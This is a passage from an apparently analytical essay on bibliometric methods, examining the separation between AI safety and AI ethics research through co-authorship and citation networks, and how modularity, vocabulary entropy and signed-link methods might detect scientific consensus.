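Part of this separation is automatic, because authors get their labels from their papers and coauthors therefore tend to get similar labels. For someone with only two papers, each paper supplies roughly half the evidence. In one of their null models, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the authors' labels, which removes this effect from the shuffled network but not from the real one, and so makes the real network look more divided by comparison. A fairer null model would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels from them.

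Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking any two that shared an author. Homophily was 71.2 per cent overall but only 46.5 per cent for safety papers, so more than half of the links from safety papers led to ethics papers. This is hard to reconcile with two isolated literatures. Prolific authors strongly affect the safety figure because each pair of papers by the same person creates a link, so someone with 20 papers creates 190. Removing the 400 most connected papers raised homophily for safety papers to 62 per cent. A minority of prolific researchers therefore seems to publish in both literatures, while most others stay closer to one.

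### Do a few people hold the two fields together?

The shortest path between two researchers is the chain of co-authors that connects them in the fewest steps. Roytburg and Miller calculated how many of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers pass through the researchers with the most co-authors. They repeated the calculation for both null models.

| Authors with the most co-authors | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
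|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (about 46 people) | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% (about 228 people) | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers and is extremely fragile. The column for shuffled labels undermines much of this. When the labels are shuffled, the top 5 per cent still carry 86.4 per cent of the paths, so only 1.7 percentage points are specific to the divide between safety and ethics. People with far more co-authors than others would connect almost any two groups into which an analyst divided the network.

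The gap is larger when the links are rewired, but rewiring also breaks up laboratories, countries and subfields, which the best-connected authors link too. As evidence of fragility, Roytburg and Miller report that after they removed 100 of the best-connected authors, the top 1 per cent carried no cross-field paths, but the same happened in both null models.

Reachability is the share of pairs of authors whom a path of a given length or shorter can connect:

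| Maximum steps | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled. But only 15.0 per cent of ethics–ethics pairs are connected, so ethics researchers are slightly less likely to be connected to each other than to safety researchers. At seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the within-group average is one percentage point and no longer statistically significant.

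The expected figure of 21.5 per cent may also be too high. Shuffling the labels gives every type of pair the same expected reachability, which is the average for the whole network. But the three observed figures average only about 18.5 per cent when weighted by the numbers of pure safety and pure ethics authors. The expected figure probably includes mixed authors, who are likely to have more papers and co-authors. Without them, the shortfall would be closer to 1.6 percentage points than 4.6.

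There is therefore good evidence of a social divide, but only weak evidence that the divide depends on a few irreplaceable people. All of this evidence concerns the 22 per cent of authors with at least two papers in the corpus, so it provides little information about newcomers.

### Reading across the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied 3,555 papers, about half from two AI ethics conferences and the rest from AI safety, including preprints from 35 safety laboratories and researchers. They had a language model read the full texts, and it found no reference to the other field in 75 per cent of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers.

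Most of the other papers mentioned the other field only in passing. Only 163 papers, under 5 per cent, discussed the other field's positions in depth or explicitly combined the concerns of both. Value alignment was the most common meeting point, while none of the papers that engaged deeply with the other field dealt with adversarial robustness. The scores behind these categories are somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's agreement with the model was modest at first, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgements, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

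Every field cites itself more than its neighbours, so these results need a baseline. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) examined papers on language processing, machine learning and computer vision from 2015 to 2024. Each community cited its own work 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as would be expected if citations were random, and nearly all citation between communities was well below the random level. The three fields share many methods and often use the same models. A comparable ratio for safety and ethics would show whether their separation is unusual or just what happens when researchers specialise.

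### Finding a field through its citations

The Map of Science from CSET, ETO's parent centre, uses citations to find research communities without naming them in advance. It groups papers with close citation links into clusters, then places strongly linked clusters near each other. A paper with unusual vocabulary can still end up in the right cluster if it cites the right work. But a study of how an AI system can learn its goals from people, for example, might be wrongly grouped with general reinforcement learning because it uses the same techniques.

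For their 2022 CSET brief, Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya looked for clusters on three areas of safety. They began with 42 clusters in which at least 5 per cent of papers matched a safety keyword and at least half were about AI. They cut these to 13 by reading titles, then read a random sample of abstracts from each and kept the eight in which at least 40 per cent of the papers seemed relevant.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
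|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62–81% |

Robustness was the most coherent area. Most of its papers were about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. The area grew rapidly from about 2017 in both the United States and China. The two most cited papers, from 2014 and 2015, introduced the problem.

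In interpretability, the European Union came a close second to the United States, and China was much further behind. CSET suggests that European privacy law, which may give people a right to have automated decisions explained, encouraged this work. The timing fits, but the citation data can't show whether the law had this effect.

Reward learning, in which a system infers its goals from people instead of being given them, fitted the idea of AI safety least well. Much of the research aimed to make robots more responsive to their users, and the most cited work was a 2009 survey of how robots learn from demonstrations. The relevance estimates for this area are also the least certain. One cluster's estimate is 81 per cent in the brief's main text but 56 per cent in an appendix.

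CSET also found a ninth cluster, with 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI. Its most cited works included Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that turned worries about advanced AI into a technical research agenda. Papers discussing AI risk in general terms therefore formed their own citation community, separate from most of the technical work on robustness and interpretability.

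This picture is several years old, and the clusters are unstable. When new papers cite old ones, the links change and the boundaries can move. The map had a major update between the analysis and its publication. By then the original clusters no longer existed in the same form, so CSET had to direct readers to the closest matches. An analyst measuring a cluster's growth needs to keep its boundary fixed or trace how it has changed.

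### Comparing citation counts fairly

The average AI safety article published between 2018 and 2023 had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI research as a whole, according to ETO. These are raw counts. Citation habits vary between fields, and older papers have had more time to collect citations, so analysts often divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year:

normalised citations = citations to the paper / average citations for papers in the same field and year

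A score of 1 means that a paper has the average number of citations for its field and year, and 2 means that it has twice the average. An invented example shows how this could erase safety's lead. Suppose that AI research consists of core machine learning, where papers average 30 citations, and applied work in areas such as medicine and engineering, where they average 10:

| | Average citations | Share of all AI articles | Share of safety articles |
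|---|---|---|---|
| Core machine learning | 30 | 30% | 90% |
| Applied AI | 10 | 70% | 10% |

Suppose articles in one field of AI average 30 citations and articles in the rest of AI average 10. If that field contains 30% of all AI articles, AI articles overall would average 16 citations (0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10). If it contains 90% of safety articles, and safety articles are cited exactly as often as others in the same field, they would average 28 (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10). These are the published averages, but the normalised score of safety research would be 1, because its whole lead would come from being concentrated in a field where articles receive more citations.

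Adjusting for the year could push the result the other way. Safety research has grown quickly, so its articles are probably newer than the average AI article and have had less time to collect citations. For example, a 2023 article with 9 citations would score 1.5 if the average for 2023 were 6, while a 2019 article with 24 citations would score only 0.8 if the average for 2019 were 30. Determining which adjustment would be larger requires the underlying data.

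Field-normalized citation scores also depend on the choice of field. If an analyst treats AI safety as its own field, the average safety paper scores 1 by definition, so the scores can only compare safety papers with each other.

American safety articles in ETO's Almanac average 48.1 citations and Chinese ones 35.5, a lead of 35 per cent. The Almanac also counts the articles among the most cited tenth for their year, which partly adjusts for age. By this measure the American lead nearly disappears, with about 13.9 per cent of American articles in the top tenth and about 13.5 per cent of Chinese ones, perhaps because Chinese output has grown much faster and so more of it is recent. Indian articles average only 13 citations, but age can't be the whole reason, because only about 4 per cent of them are in the top tenth for their year.

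A small number of papers can also dominate an average. Google's 363 safety articles average 199.5 citations, by far the highest figure among the leading organisations. The 119 articles in the top tenth for their year account for nearly nine-tenths of those citations. The other 244 average about 33, so 199.5 is not typical of Google's safety research.

### Why authors cite

Counting every citation as a sign of influence can mislead, because authors cite for many reasons. Some cite work to disagree with it, as Martin pointed out. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 5.5 per cent of the ethics papers that refer to AI safety as "radical confrontation", compared with 0.9 per cent of the safety papers that refer to ethics. Some of these ethics papers argue that worrying about loss of control assumes deployed systems work better than they often do.

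Other references are shorthand for an idea. The cluster on AI futures includes *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. CSET suspects that many authors cite it only for Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard can be easy for computers and vice versa. Authors may also cite a paper because a reviewer might expect it, a colleague wrote it, or it is widely cited.

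Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, acknowledge that citations are unequal and biased, but argue that they are still informative in large numbers. If one field's share of another's references rises markedly, its influence on that field has probably grown. This inference is reasonable as long as the reasons for citing stay roughly the same. It would be less reliable for AI ethics and AI safety if the argument between them became more heated, because they would also cite each other more often to criticize.

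### Influence on researchers and companies

A paper can influence other safety researchers, machine learning in general, the practices of AI companies, or public policy. Influence on one of these doesn't imply influence on another, and a total citation count combines at least the first two. Suppose one paper has 500 citations, 450 of them from safety research, and another has 200, 150 of them from elsewhere in machine learning. By this measure, the first has had more influence on safety researchers, but the second has had three times as much influence outside the field.

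*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) uses 792,018 citing works to measure how 7,332 ICLR papers are cited outside AI. Papers that connected existing topics drew a larger share of their citations from outside AI, whereas papers that started new topics more consistently attracted at least one outside citation. The same method could separate citations by safety research from citations by the rest of AI, provided that the analyst could classify the citing papers reliably.

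The evidence that safety research influences machine learning more broadly is so far indirect. One of the two founding papers on adversarial examples had more than 6,000 citations when CSET published its brief, while the three robustness clusters contained only 6,154 papers. Unless nearly all of those papers cited it, many of its citations came from outside the clusters. But this paper is exceptional, so it is weak evidence of the influence of typical safety research.

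A safety paper can be cited without anyone having checked its results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. The sample is too small to establish how rare such checks are. Even if a quarter of all alignment papers cited one, about 6 per cent of random samples of ten would include no paper that did. A new paper also can't cite a replication that hasn't been done yet, so a better test would be to look for replications published afterwards.

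Influence on companies is even harder to trace. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found that the language of safety had largely displaced that of ethics in OpenAI's communication with wider audiences. When "ethics" did appear, it was often in references and footnotes, in examples of disallowed content, or in general appeals to social norms. This suggests that the safety field has had more influence than the ethics field on how the company describes its work, but it doesn't show whether the company's engineers use the safety field's methods. More direct evidence would be developer documentation that names the research behind a safeguard, followed by tests of whether the safeguard works in the deployed product.

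### Influence on policy

Overton, a searchable index launched in 2019, records the research and other policy documents that policy documents cite. These citations show attention from policymakers, or at least from the people who write policy documents (*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, 2026). Szomszor and Adie (2022), in *Overton*, compared the index with peer reviewers' assessments of the impact of British research and found a correlation in some disciplines but not all. They considered the coverage good enough for citation analysis in topics such as health, economics, social care and the environment. Adie works for Overton. The index's coverage of AI would need to be checked separately.

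Formal citations also miss much of the influence research has on policy. Overton warns that this influence may involve years of projects and conversations, and that officials often cite a blog post or news story about the research instead of the research itself. A safety paper could therefore shape a rule without appearing in the index.

Information Matters' *How Does Scientific Research Influence Policymaking?* (2025) describes an analysis of 9,963 policy documents about AI and more than 1.6 million citation links to research articles. About 94 per cent of the citation pathways were indirect, which suggests that much of the research that reaches policymakers does so through reports and other intermediate documents. But citing one report with 1,000 references could create 1,000 indirect pathways, even if the policymaker read only the report's summary.

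Reputation also seems to affect who is cited. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows* (2025) looked at 230,737 papers cited by intergovernmental organisations between 2015 and 2023. Authors whose work had already appeared in policy documents were more likely to have later work cited. Officials may return to these authors because the research is useful or because the names are familiar, and the citation record alone can't distinguish the two.

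The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is an intermediate document that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote to give governments a shared account of the evidence. It lists 1,451 references, with an asterisk beside those that an AI company published or that had more than half of their authors working at one. Of the first 115 references, which mostly concern how AI systems work and what they can do, 49 have an asterisk (43 per cent), compared with 8 of the last 94 (9 per cent), which mostly concern society's ability to withstand shocks.

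Industry's share therefore depends heavily on the subject, and neither group of references represents the whole list. The asterisks also undercount industry's work. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, has no asterisk, although most of its authors worked at Google. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions doesn't have one either. But many of the marked entries are companies' descriptions of their own models. Bengio and colleagues had to cite these to say anything about the products. This gives companies some control over the evidence, but citing their descriptions doesn't mean accepting their conclusions.

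About half of the report's first 115 references are preprints. A count of papers at selective conferences would miss any of these that never appeared at one, even though they were cited in a document written for governments. However, the report makes no policy recommendations, so a citation in it doesn't show that any government acted on the research. More than 30 countries and international organisations also nominated advisers who commented on drafts, and citation counts don't measure what those advisers learned in the process.

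An alternative is to look for ideas in the policies themselves. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) piloted a way to classify more than 950 governance documents by the risks, actors and industries they cover. This method can detect a rule on testing for dangerous capabilities, for example, even if the document has no references, but it can't show where the idea came from. Combining the two approaches would give stronger evidence, especially if the officials who drafted a rule confirmed in interviews that they had used the research.

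### Is AI safety insular?

Critics argue that AI safety researchers listen too much to one another. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about catastrophic risk have built their own system of training programmes, funders and online forums, concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Many of them are also friends, housemates or partners. The article argues that in a community this small, groupthink can be mistaken for truth and a few ideas can dominate. Much of the money comes from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The most prominent donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder.

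The article gives two examples of possible harm. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's internal computations, ignore mainstream academic work and rediscover existing methods. Other researchers compare studies of scheming in AI systems to research on ape language about 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language read too much into the animals' behaviour. They point out that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most papers on scheming, and that people who expect dangerous behaviour may be too ready to see it.

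Safety researchers have several replies. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with overworked reviewers handing papers to chatbots. Forums offer quick and detailed criticism, and anyone can read the work for free. It is also easier to start a project with people one already trusts. And the field was isolated partly because most academics, until recently, dismissed its concerns as fringe.

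These replies explain why the community developed as it did, but only the point about forums addresses the worry that its ideas get too little outside scrutiny. Criticism on forums comes largely from people who share the community's assumptions. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in mainstream venues, some told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

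The argument fits some parts of the field better than others. Only about one in six of the 2026 safety papers at ICLR and ICML had a known link to an established safety organisation or funder, so most authors who now publish on safety at these conferences are probably outside the close-knit community that critics describe. That community may still strongly influence which problems others study.

Measures of citation diversity could test the argument, but they need the right categories. Wahle and colleagues used an index based on the share of citations, p, that goes to each of 23 broad fields:

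diversity = 1 − Σ p²

The index is 0 when all citations go to one field and rises as they spread out. For language processing, it fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. About 82 per cent of the field's citations went to computer science, which by itself limits the index to about 0.33. Insularity is therefore not unique to AI safety, and language processing, whose members complain about interpretability researchers, is open to the same criticism. But the index couldn't be used to test that complaint, because safety, interpretability and most language processing would all count as computer science.

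A better test would look for the rediscoveries themselves. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* searched for simultaneous discoveries, pairs of papers from the same year that shared no authors and didn't cite each other but occupied very similar places in later research. Such pairs were about ten times rarer in AI than in physics, perhaps because AI researchers post preprints quickly and soon cite each other. An analyst could adapt the method to pair recent interpretability papers with language-processing papers from several years earlier. Specialists would then need to read the closest matches to judge whether the newer paper had repeated an old method or improved on it. If repeats were no more common than between other neighbouring fields, the complaint would be much weaker.

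## Whether publications show researchers coming to agree

People cite their opponents as well as their allies, so a citation shows attention rather than agreement. Researchers can survey specialists about their beliefs, but sociologists have also tried to detect agreement from publications alone. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, Shwed and Bearman (2010) argued that as scientists come to accept a claim, the divisions in its citation network become less important to the network as a whole.

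They tested this on claims that scientists now treat as facts, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. They then applied it to two questions still in dispute: whether mobile phones cause cancer, and whether vaccines are linked to autism.

### Measuring divisions in a citation network

The method relies on modularity, the measure applied above to safety and ethics researchers. There the two groups were fixed in advance. Here, software searches for the grouping of papers that gives the highest score. Traag, in *Algorithms and Dynamical Models for Communities and Reputation in Social Networks*, gives a formula equivalent to this one, summed over all groups:

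modularity = Σ [links inside the group / all links − (link ends in the group / all link ends)²]

Suppose a literature contains two equal groups of papers and 100 citations, with 45 inside each group and 10 between them. Each group has half of the link ends, so modularity is 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40. If the counts later change to 30 inside each group and 40 between them, modularity falls to 2 × (0.30 − 0.25) = 0.10.

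Modularity also depends on the size of the network, so Shwed and Bearman scaled it by the logarithm of the number of papers. This adjustment can create a trend even when modularity is constant. Suppose modularity stayed at 0.6 while a literature grew from 34 to 1,282 papers, as safety research did at Silva and Oduro's ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Dividing by the natural logarithm would cut the score by about half, from 0.170 to 0.084. That could be the right correction if larger literatures with the same divisions normally have higher modularity, but the logarithm is only a rough guide to how much higher.

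Shwed and Bearman described three paths that a literature can take:

| Path | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral | Researchers quickly settle the first question, then use the answer to ask new ones | Human causes of climate change |
| Cyclical | Researchers keep returning to the old question | Smoking and cancer in the 1950s |
| Flat | Researchers keep responding to irrelevant criticism from outside the field | Autism and vaccines |

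On the spiral path, modularity falls and then stays low, because papers on the new questions still cite a common core. In the simpler case of coffee, scientists accepted without dispute that it does not cause cancer, according to the project's report on Grantome, a database of research grants.

The same report found that the network unexpectedly indicated strong disagreement in smoking research during the 1970s. Interviews showed that the scientists responsible had been trying to develop a safer cigarette. They may have accepted that ordinary cigarettes cause cancer, so the division could have reflected different goals rather than different beliefs.

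### What the method found about same-sex parents

In two same-sex marriage cases that the US Supreme Court heard in 2013, lawyers disagreed about whether social scientists had reached a consensus on how children of same-sex couples fare. To find out, adams and Light applied Shwed and Bearman's method to 19,430 publications (*Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, 2015). They built a series of overlapping networks, each covering a period as long as the median age of a citation. Adjusted modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell sharply until the mid-1990s, and then stayed low.

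This suggested that researchers agreed, but didn't show what they agreed on. To find out, adams and Light read the most cited tenth of the papers from four periods. The early studies were mostly interviews with small samples, and their results were mixed. By about 1990, researchers were comparing single parents with other single parents, to separate the effects of a parent's sexuality from those of a family breaking up. They had begun to find no differences. Most of the papers adams and Light read from the two later periods also found none.

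The search terms had also brought in unrelated work, such as twin studies and research on children who were themselves gay. As a check, adams and Light started from the references in three legal briefs and a statement by paediatricians, then followed citations outwards. The smallest of the resulting networks had 523 papers. Modularity fell in these networks too, but consensus seemed to arrive later in the narrower ones. The apparent date of an agreement therefore depends on which papers the analyst includes. This would be a serious problem in AI safety, where reasonable definitions of the field select very different papers.

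Official statements don't reliably confirm the date either. The US Surgeon General's first report on smoking came out before modularity in the smoking literature had settled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its 1995 report just after the steep fall in modularity in the climate literature, and its 2007 report long after.

Markman recounts in *Coffee Conundrum Shows How Trouble Is Brewing in Lifestyle Cancer Research* that the World Health Organization had listed coffee as a potential carcinogen for 25 years before reversing its position. The reversal came in 2016, six years after Shwed and Bearman had counted the question as settled. Their network analysis may have detected an agreement that the agency was slow to recognise, or researchers may have stopped arguing before the evidence was strong enough for the agency.

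A harder test would include claims that scientists once accepted and later abandoned. If modularity fell just as far for those, it would still measure agreement, but a fall would give little reason to believe a claim.

### Hostile citations and missing ones

In *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012) objected that Shwed and Bearman had treated every citation as supportive and a lack of citations as a sign of disagreement. Traag's thesis describes their tests in detail.

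They began with the citation networks for smoking and for solar radiation as causes of cancer. A hundred times for each year, they picked 5 or 10 per cent of the citations at random, treated them as hostile, and had software regroup the papers. Treating even 5 per cent as hostile changed the groups more than rerunning the software alone did.

They then looked at which words distinguished the groups in the smoking literature. Some groups specialised in a type of cancer, such as lung or breast cancer. Others studied a particular gene or two cancer-causing chemicals in tobacco. These groups seem to reflect different specialities rather than disagreement. A lung cancer researcher may rarely cite work on breast cancer simply because it isn't relevant.

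Bruggeman and colleagues' last example was a debate about the integration of minorities in the Netherlands. Coders had already recorded the tone of each reference to other people or organisations in 149 long newspaper articles, finding 318 positive, 531 negative and 930 neutral references. Bruggeman and colleagues left out the neutral ones. When they treated all the others as positive, the software found several groups. When they separated positive from negative references, it found two large camps. Most members of one camp warned about mass migration and radical Islam, while most in the other objected to the stigmatisation of Muslims and other minorities. Members of the two camps often referred to each other, mostly to disagree.

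This shows that opponents don't necessarily ignore each other, but it probably exaggerates the problem for science. About 63 per cent of the positive and negative references were hostile, and scientists are usually more polite. It is uncertain how much more polite they are, because *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* reports little empirical evidence on how common disagreement is. Even a few hostile citations can matter. For example, adams and Light note that several papers cited a prominent critic of the consensus on same-sex parenting only to rebut him. In a network that doesn't label citations as positive or negative, those citations would make the critic look like part of the consensus.

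In *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman (2012) replied that their critics had misunderstood the role of groups in the method. They also argued that labelling citations as friendly or hostile would require expert judgement, and that the point of their article had been to avoid such judgement.

Their reply is fairly convincing about the random relabelling. The method uses the overall modularity score, and Bruggeman and colleagues showed that hostile citations can change which papers are grouped together, but not that such citations would change the trend in the score. The evidence about specialities is harder to answer. If the groups are specialities, modularity can fall because researchers in different specialities have started to use each other's results, even if no dispute has ended. A fierce dispute within one speciality might not show up in the score.

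Modularity can also change for reasons unrelated to any dispute. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* examined two HIV/AIDS journals from 1988 to 2008, linking articles that shared references. Modularity generally rose, but it dropped sharply in both journals after they began to label articles by discipline. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* found that modularity fell from above 0.7 to below 0.4 in the literature on the journal impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited, and plausibly interprets the fall as consolidation. But researchers can build a tightly connected literature about an indicator and still disagree about whether anyone should use it.

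### Looking for agreement in vocabulary

In *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016) analyzed words instead of citations. They drew on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that a mature science has a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and questions. They expected researchers with a paradigm to concentrate on a small number of terms. They also expected the central terms to stay the same while researchers picked up and dropped many peripheral ones as they tested new ideas and discarded most of them.

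Their measure of consensus is based on entropy, which shows how evenly a vocabulary is used. If p is a term's share of all the words in a body of text, then:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Four terms used equally often have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four terms. If their shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, entropy falls to about 1.36 bits. Evans and colleagues divided entropy by its maximum and subtracted the result from 1:

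consensus = 1 − entropy / log₂(number of different terms)

The consensus score is 0 for the equal shares and about 0.32 for the unequal ones. This entropy describes only words, so a concentrated vocabulary doesn't mean that researchers have become more certain.

To measure change, they compared the vocabulary of each three-year period with that of the period before:

rapid discovery = 1 − terms in both periods / √(terms in the earlier period × terms in the later period)

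stability = Σ (earlier count × later count) / √(Σ earlier count² × Σ later count²)

The rapid-discovery score counts all terms equally, while the stability score gives more weight to frequent ones. Suppose "reward" appears 20 times in each of two periods, and each period also has four other terms that appear once and only in that period. Only one of the five terms in the first period appears again in the second, so rapid discovery is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. But that term makes up 20 of the 24 occurrences in each period, so stability is 400/404, or about 0.99.

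Evans and colleagues applied the three measures to the titles and abstracts of 167,959 articles from 1991 to 2011:

| Measure | How the disciplines ranked |
|---|---|
| Consensus | Natural sciences above social sciences; economics and psychology above sociology and political science |
| Rapid discovery | Natural sciences above social sciences, but chemistry and biology above physics, and sociology and political science above economics and psychology |
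| Stability | Physics, chemistry, mathematics, economics, biology, psychology, sociology, political science |

The rankings for consensus and stability are close to academics' usual ordering of these disciplines from "hard" to "soft". Disciplines with higher consensus scores also tended to score higher on the other two measures, as Kuhn's theory predicts, although the sample was only eight disciplines.

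The amount of text could explain part of the consensus ranking. In the last period, the samples contained about 983,000 words for physics, 799,000 for chemistry, 373,000 for biology, 185,000 each for economics and mathematics, 109,000 for psychology, and 60,000 each for political science and sociology, which is nearly the same order as the ranking. Larger samples contain more rare words, which raise the maximum entropy much more than the actual entropy. Adding four rare terms that made up only 1 per cent of all uses to the four unequal terms above would raise the consensus score from 0.32 to 0.52, even though the language had barely changed.

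Evans and colleagues found similar results with broader samples and with phrases of up to five words, but neither check necessarily removes the difference in the amount of text from each discipline. Comparing equal amounts of text would remove it. A study of AI safety would need to do the same, because the rapid growth in papers could by itself raise the consensus score.

The rapid-discovery score may partly reflect naming habits. Chemists used about 36,000 different words in the last period, compared with 27,000 in physics, even though the physics sample was larger. Many of the chemists' words could be names of compounds that appeared in a single study. The names of AI models could have a similar effect in safety research, because researchers test current models and stop mentioning them when newer ones come out.

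Shared references are another possible sign of agreement, although two papers can share most of their references and still reach opposite conclusions. *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences* compared papers published at almost the same time, so that authors were unlikely to have copied each other's references.

### A test for one proposition

The modularity calculated above for Roytburg and Miller's AI safety network is based on who writes papers together, not on which claims they accept. A single score for the entire field would also be hard to interpret, because it would combine many separate questions. Evans and colleagues note that Shwed and Bearman intended their method for particular debates rather than whole disciplines, where some disagreement is normal.

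An analyst could choose one proposition instead, such as the earlier example that a lie detector built on one language model will still work on much more capable ones. The test could go as follows:

1. Define in advance which results would support the proposition and which would dispute it. The definition should say how much more capable the second model has to be, and how accurate the detector.
2. Collect the relevant papers, including preprints and company reports, by searching for keywords and following citations. Repeat the analysis on a narrower core of papers, as adams and Light did.
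3. Label each paper as supporting the proposition, disputing it or not testing it.
4. Read the text around each citation and label the citation as supporting, disputing or neutral.
5. Build a network for each year, covering that year and perhaps the two before it. Divide it into groups using both supporting and disputing links.
6. Compare the results with the two kinds of null model described earlier, rewired links and shuffled labels. The rewiring should not let a paper cite work from the future.

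The third step provides a simple measure of agreement. *Here's Your Evidence* (2024), a study of COVID-19 discussions on Twitter, defines scientific consensus as:

consensus = supporting papers / (supporting papers + disputing papers)

If 12 papers support a proposition and 8 dispute it, the level of support is 60 per cent. If these were a random sample of a larger literature, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 39 to 78 per cent, which is too wide to detect a modest change. A network of 20 papers would also be too small for a meaningful modularity score. The test therefore suits only propositions that many teams have studied, and for newer ones the analyst would do better to read the papers.

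*Community detection in networks with positive and negative links* (Traag and Bruggeman, 2008) describes a method that can be used for the fifth step. It extends an existing grouping method to include hostile links, and favours groups with many friendly links and few hostile ones inside them. When tested on international alliances and disputes from 1993 to 2001, the method divided the world into six power blocs.

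Language models can label thousands of citations at little cost, which weakens Shwed and Bearman's argument against labelling. But if hostile citations are as rare as safety papers in AI research, even a low error rate could make many of the "hostile" labels wrong. People would need to check a sample of the citations given each label, preferably before seeing the model's answer.

In *Evaluating a European knowledge hub on climate change in agriculture*, most of the fall in the co-authorship network's modularity disappears when the network is compared with random networks of the same size. Modularity fell from 0.85 in 2008–2010 to 0.76 in 2012–2014, which could suggest that separate groups were coming together, but it also fell from 0.27 to 0.20 in the random networks. The gap therefore shrank only from 0.58 to 0.56. The random networks did not account for some authors having many more co-authors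 than others, so a stricter null model could change the result again.

### From agreement to knowledge

Even a perfect measure of agreement would not show that researchers are right. Their agreement is evidence for a claim only if they would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Suppose an analyst gives a claim a 50 per cent chance of being true before learning that researchers accept it. If researchers would accept it 90 per cent of the time when true and 30 per cent when false, their acceptance should raise that chance to 75 per cent. If they would accept it 80 per cent of the time even when false, the chance should rise only to about 53 per cent. The analyst can rarely tell from publications alone how likely researchers would be to accept the claim if it were false, but can use them to look for reasons why that likelihood might be high.

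Researchers may seem to agree because journals publish only some of the results. Suppose 20 teams test a lie detector on stronger AI models, and it works for 6 teams and fails for 14. If all 6 successes but only 2 of the failures are published, 75 per cent of the published results are favourable, even though the detector failed for most teams. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* points out that a scientific claim becomes a "fact" when the relevant community accepts it, which doesn't guarantee that it is true. After that, editors rarely want studies that only confirm the claim, and researchers stop presenting it as a hypothesis. A lack of open disagreement may then mean that few people are still testing it. An analyst could look for recent direct tests and ask teams about unpublished results.

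Communities can also settle on the wrong answer without any bias in publication. *Misinformation Groupthink* (2019) describes computer models in which scientists share evidence and change their theories in response. These communities often reach the correct answer, because someone who doubts the accepted theory gathers new data and persuades others. Social influence can prevent this. In the model in *Cooperation, Creativity and Closure*, the consensus a community reaches can depend on how its early discussions went. Such models show how mistaken agreement could arise but don't measure how often it does. They are still a reason to check whether anyone has the means to test the minority view.

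Shared methods can make a body of evidence look stronger than it is. If 40 teams test the same open-weight model and use the same program to score the answers, a flaw in either could affect them all. A standard formula gives the number of fully independent studies that would carry as much information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of studies and r is the correlation between their errors. With 40 studies, the effective number of studies is about 8 if the correlation is 0.1 and about 2 if it is 0.5. Nobody knows the correlation for most safety questions, but analysts can count how many different models, datasets and scoring methods lie behind the results. A result that holds across several of each deserves more confidence than one that many papers have repeated on the same model.

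Shared funding raises a similar concern, since researchers may avoid conclusions that would disappoint their funder. But the funder's interests don't necessarily determine what researchers find. *Robust Science* (Shwed, 2015) reports that the tobacco industry's collaboration with scientists on a less hazardous cigarette led them toward discovering the dangers of passive smoking. For a safety claim, an analyst could check whether researchers with different funders reach the same conclusion, including any who would benefit if it were false.

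Agreement can also rise because dissenters leave. Suppose six teams support a claim and four dispute it. If the four lose their funding or move to other subjects, the published consensus rises from 60 to 100 per cent without anyone changing their mind. Following the same researchers over time would show whether the doubters had changed their position or stopped publishing on the claim. If three of the four later published results in favour of it, that would be much better evidence that researchers were coming to agree than if all four had stopped. Interviews could establish why researchers left.

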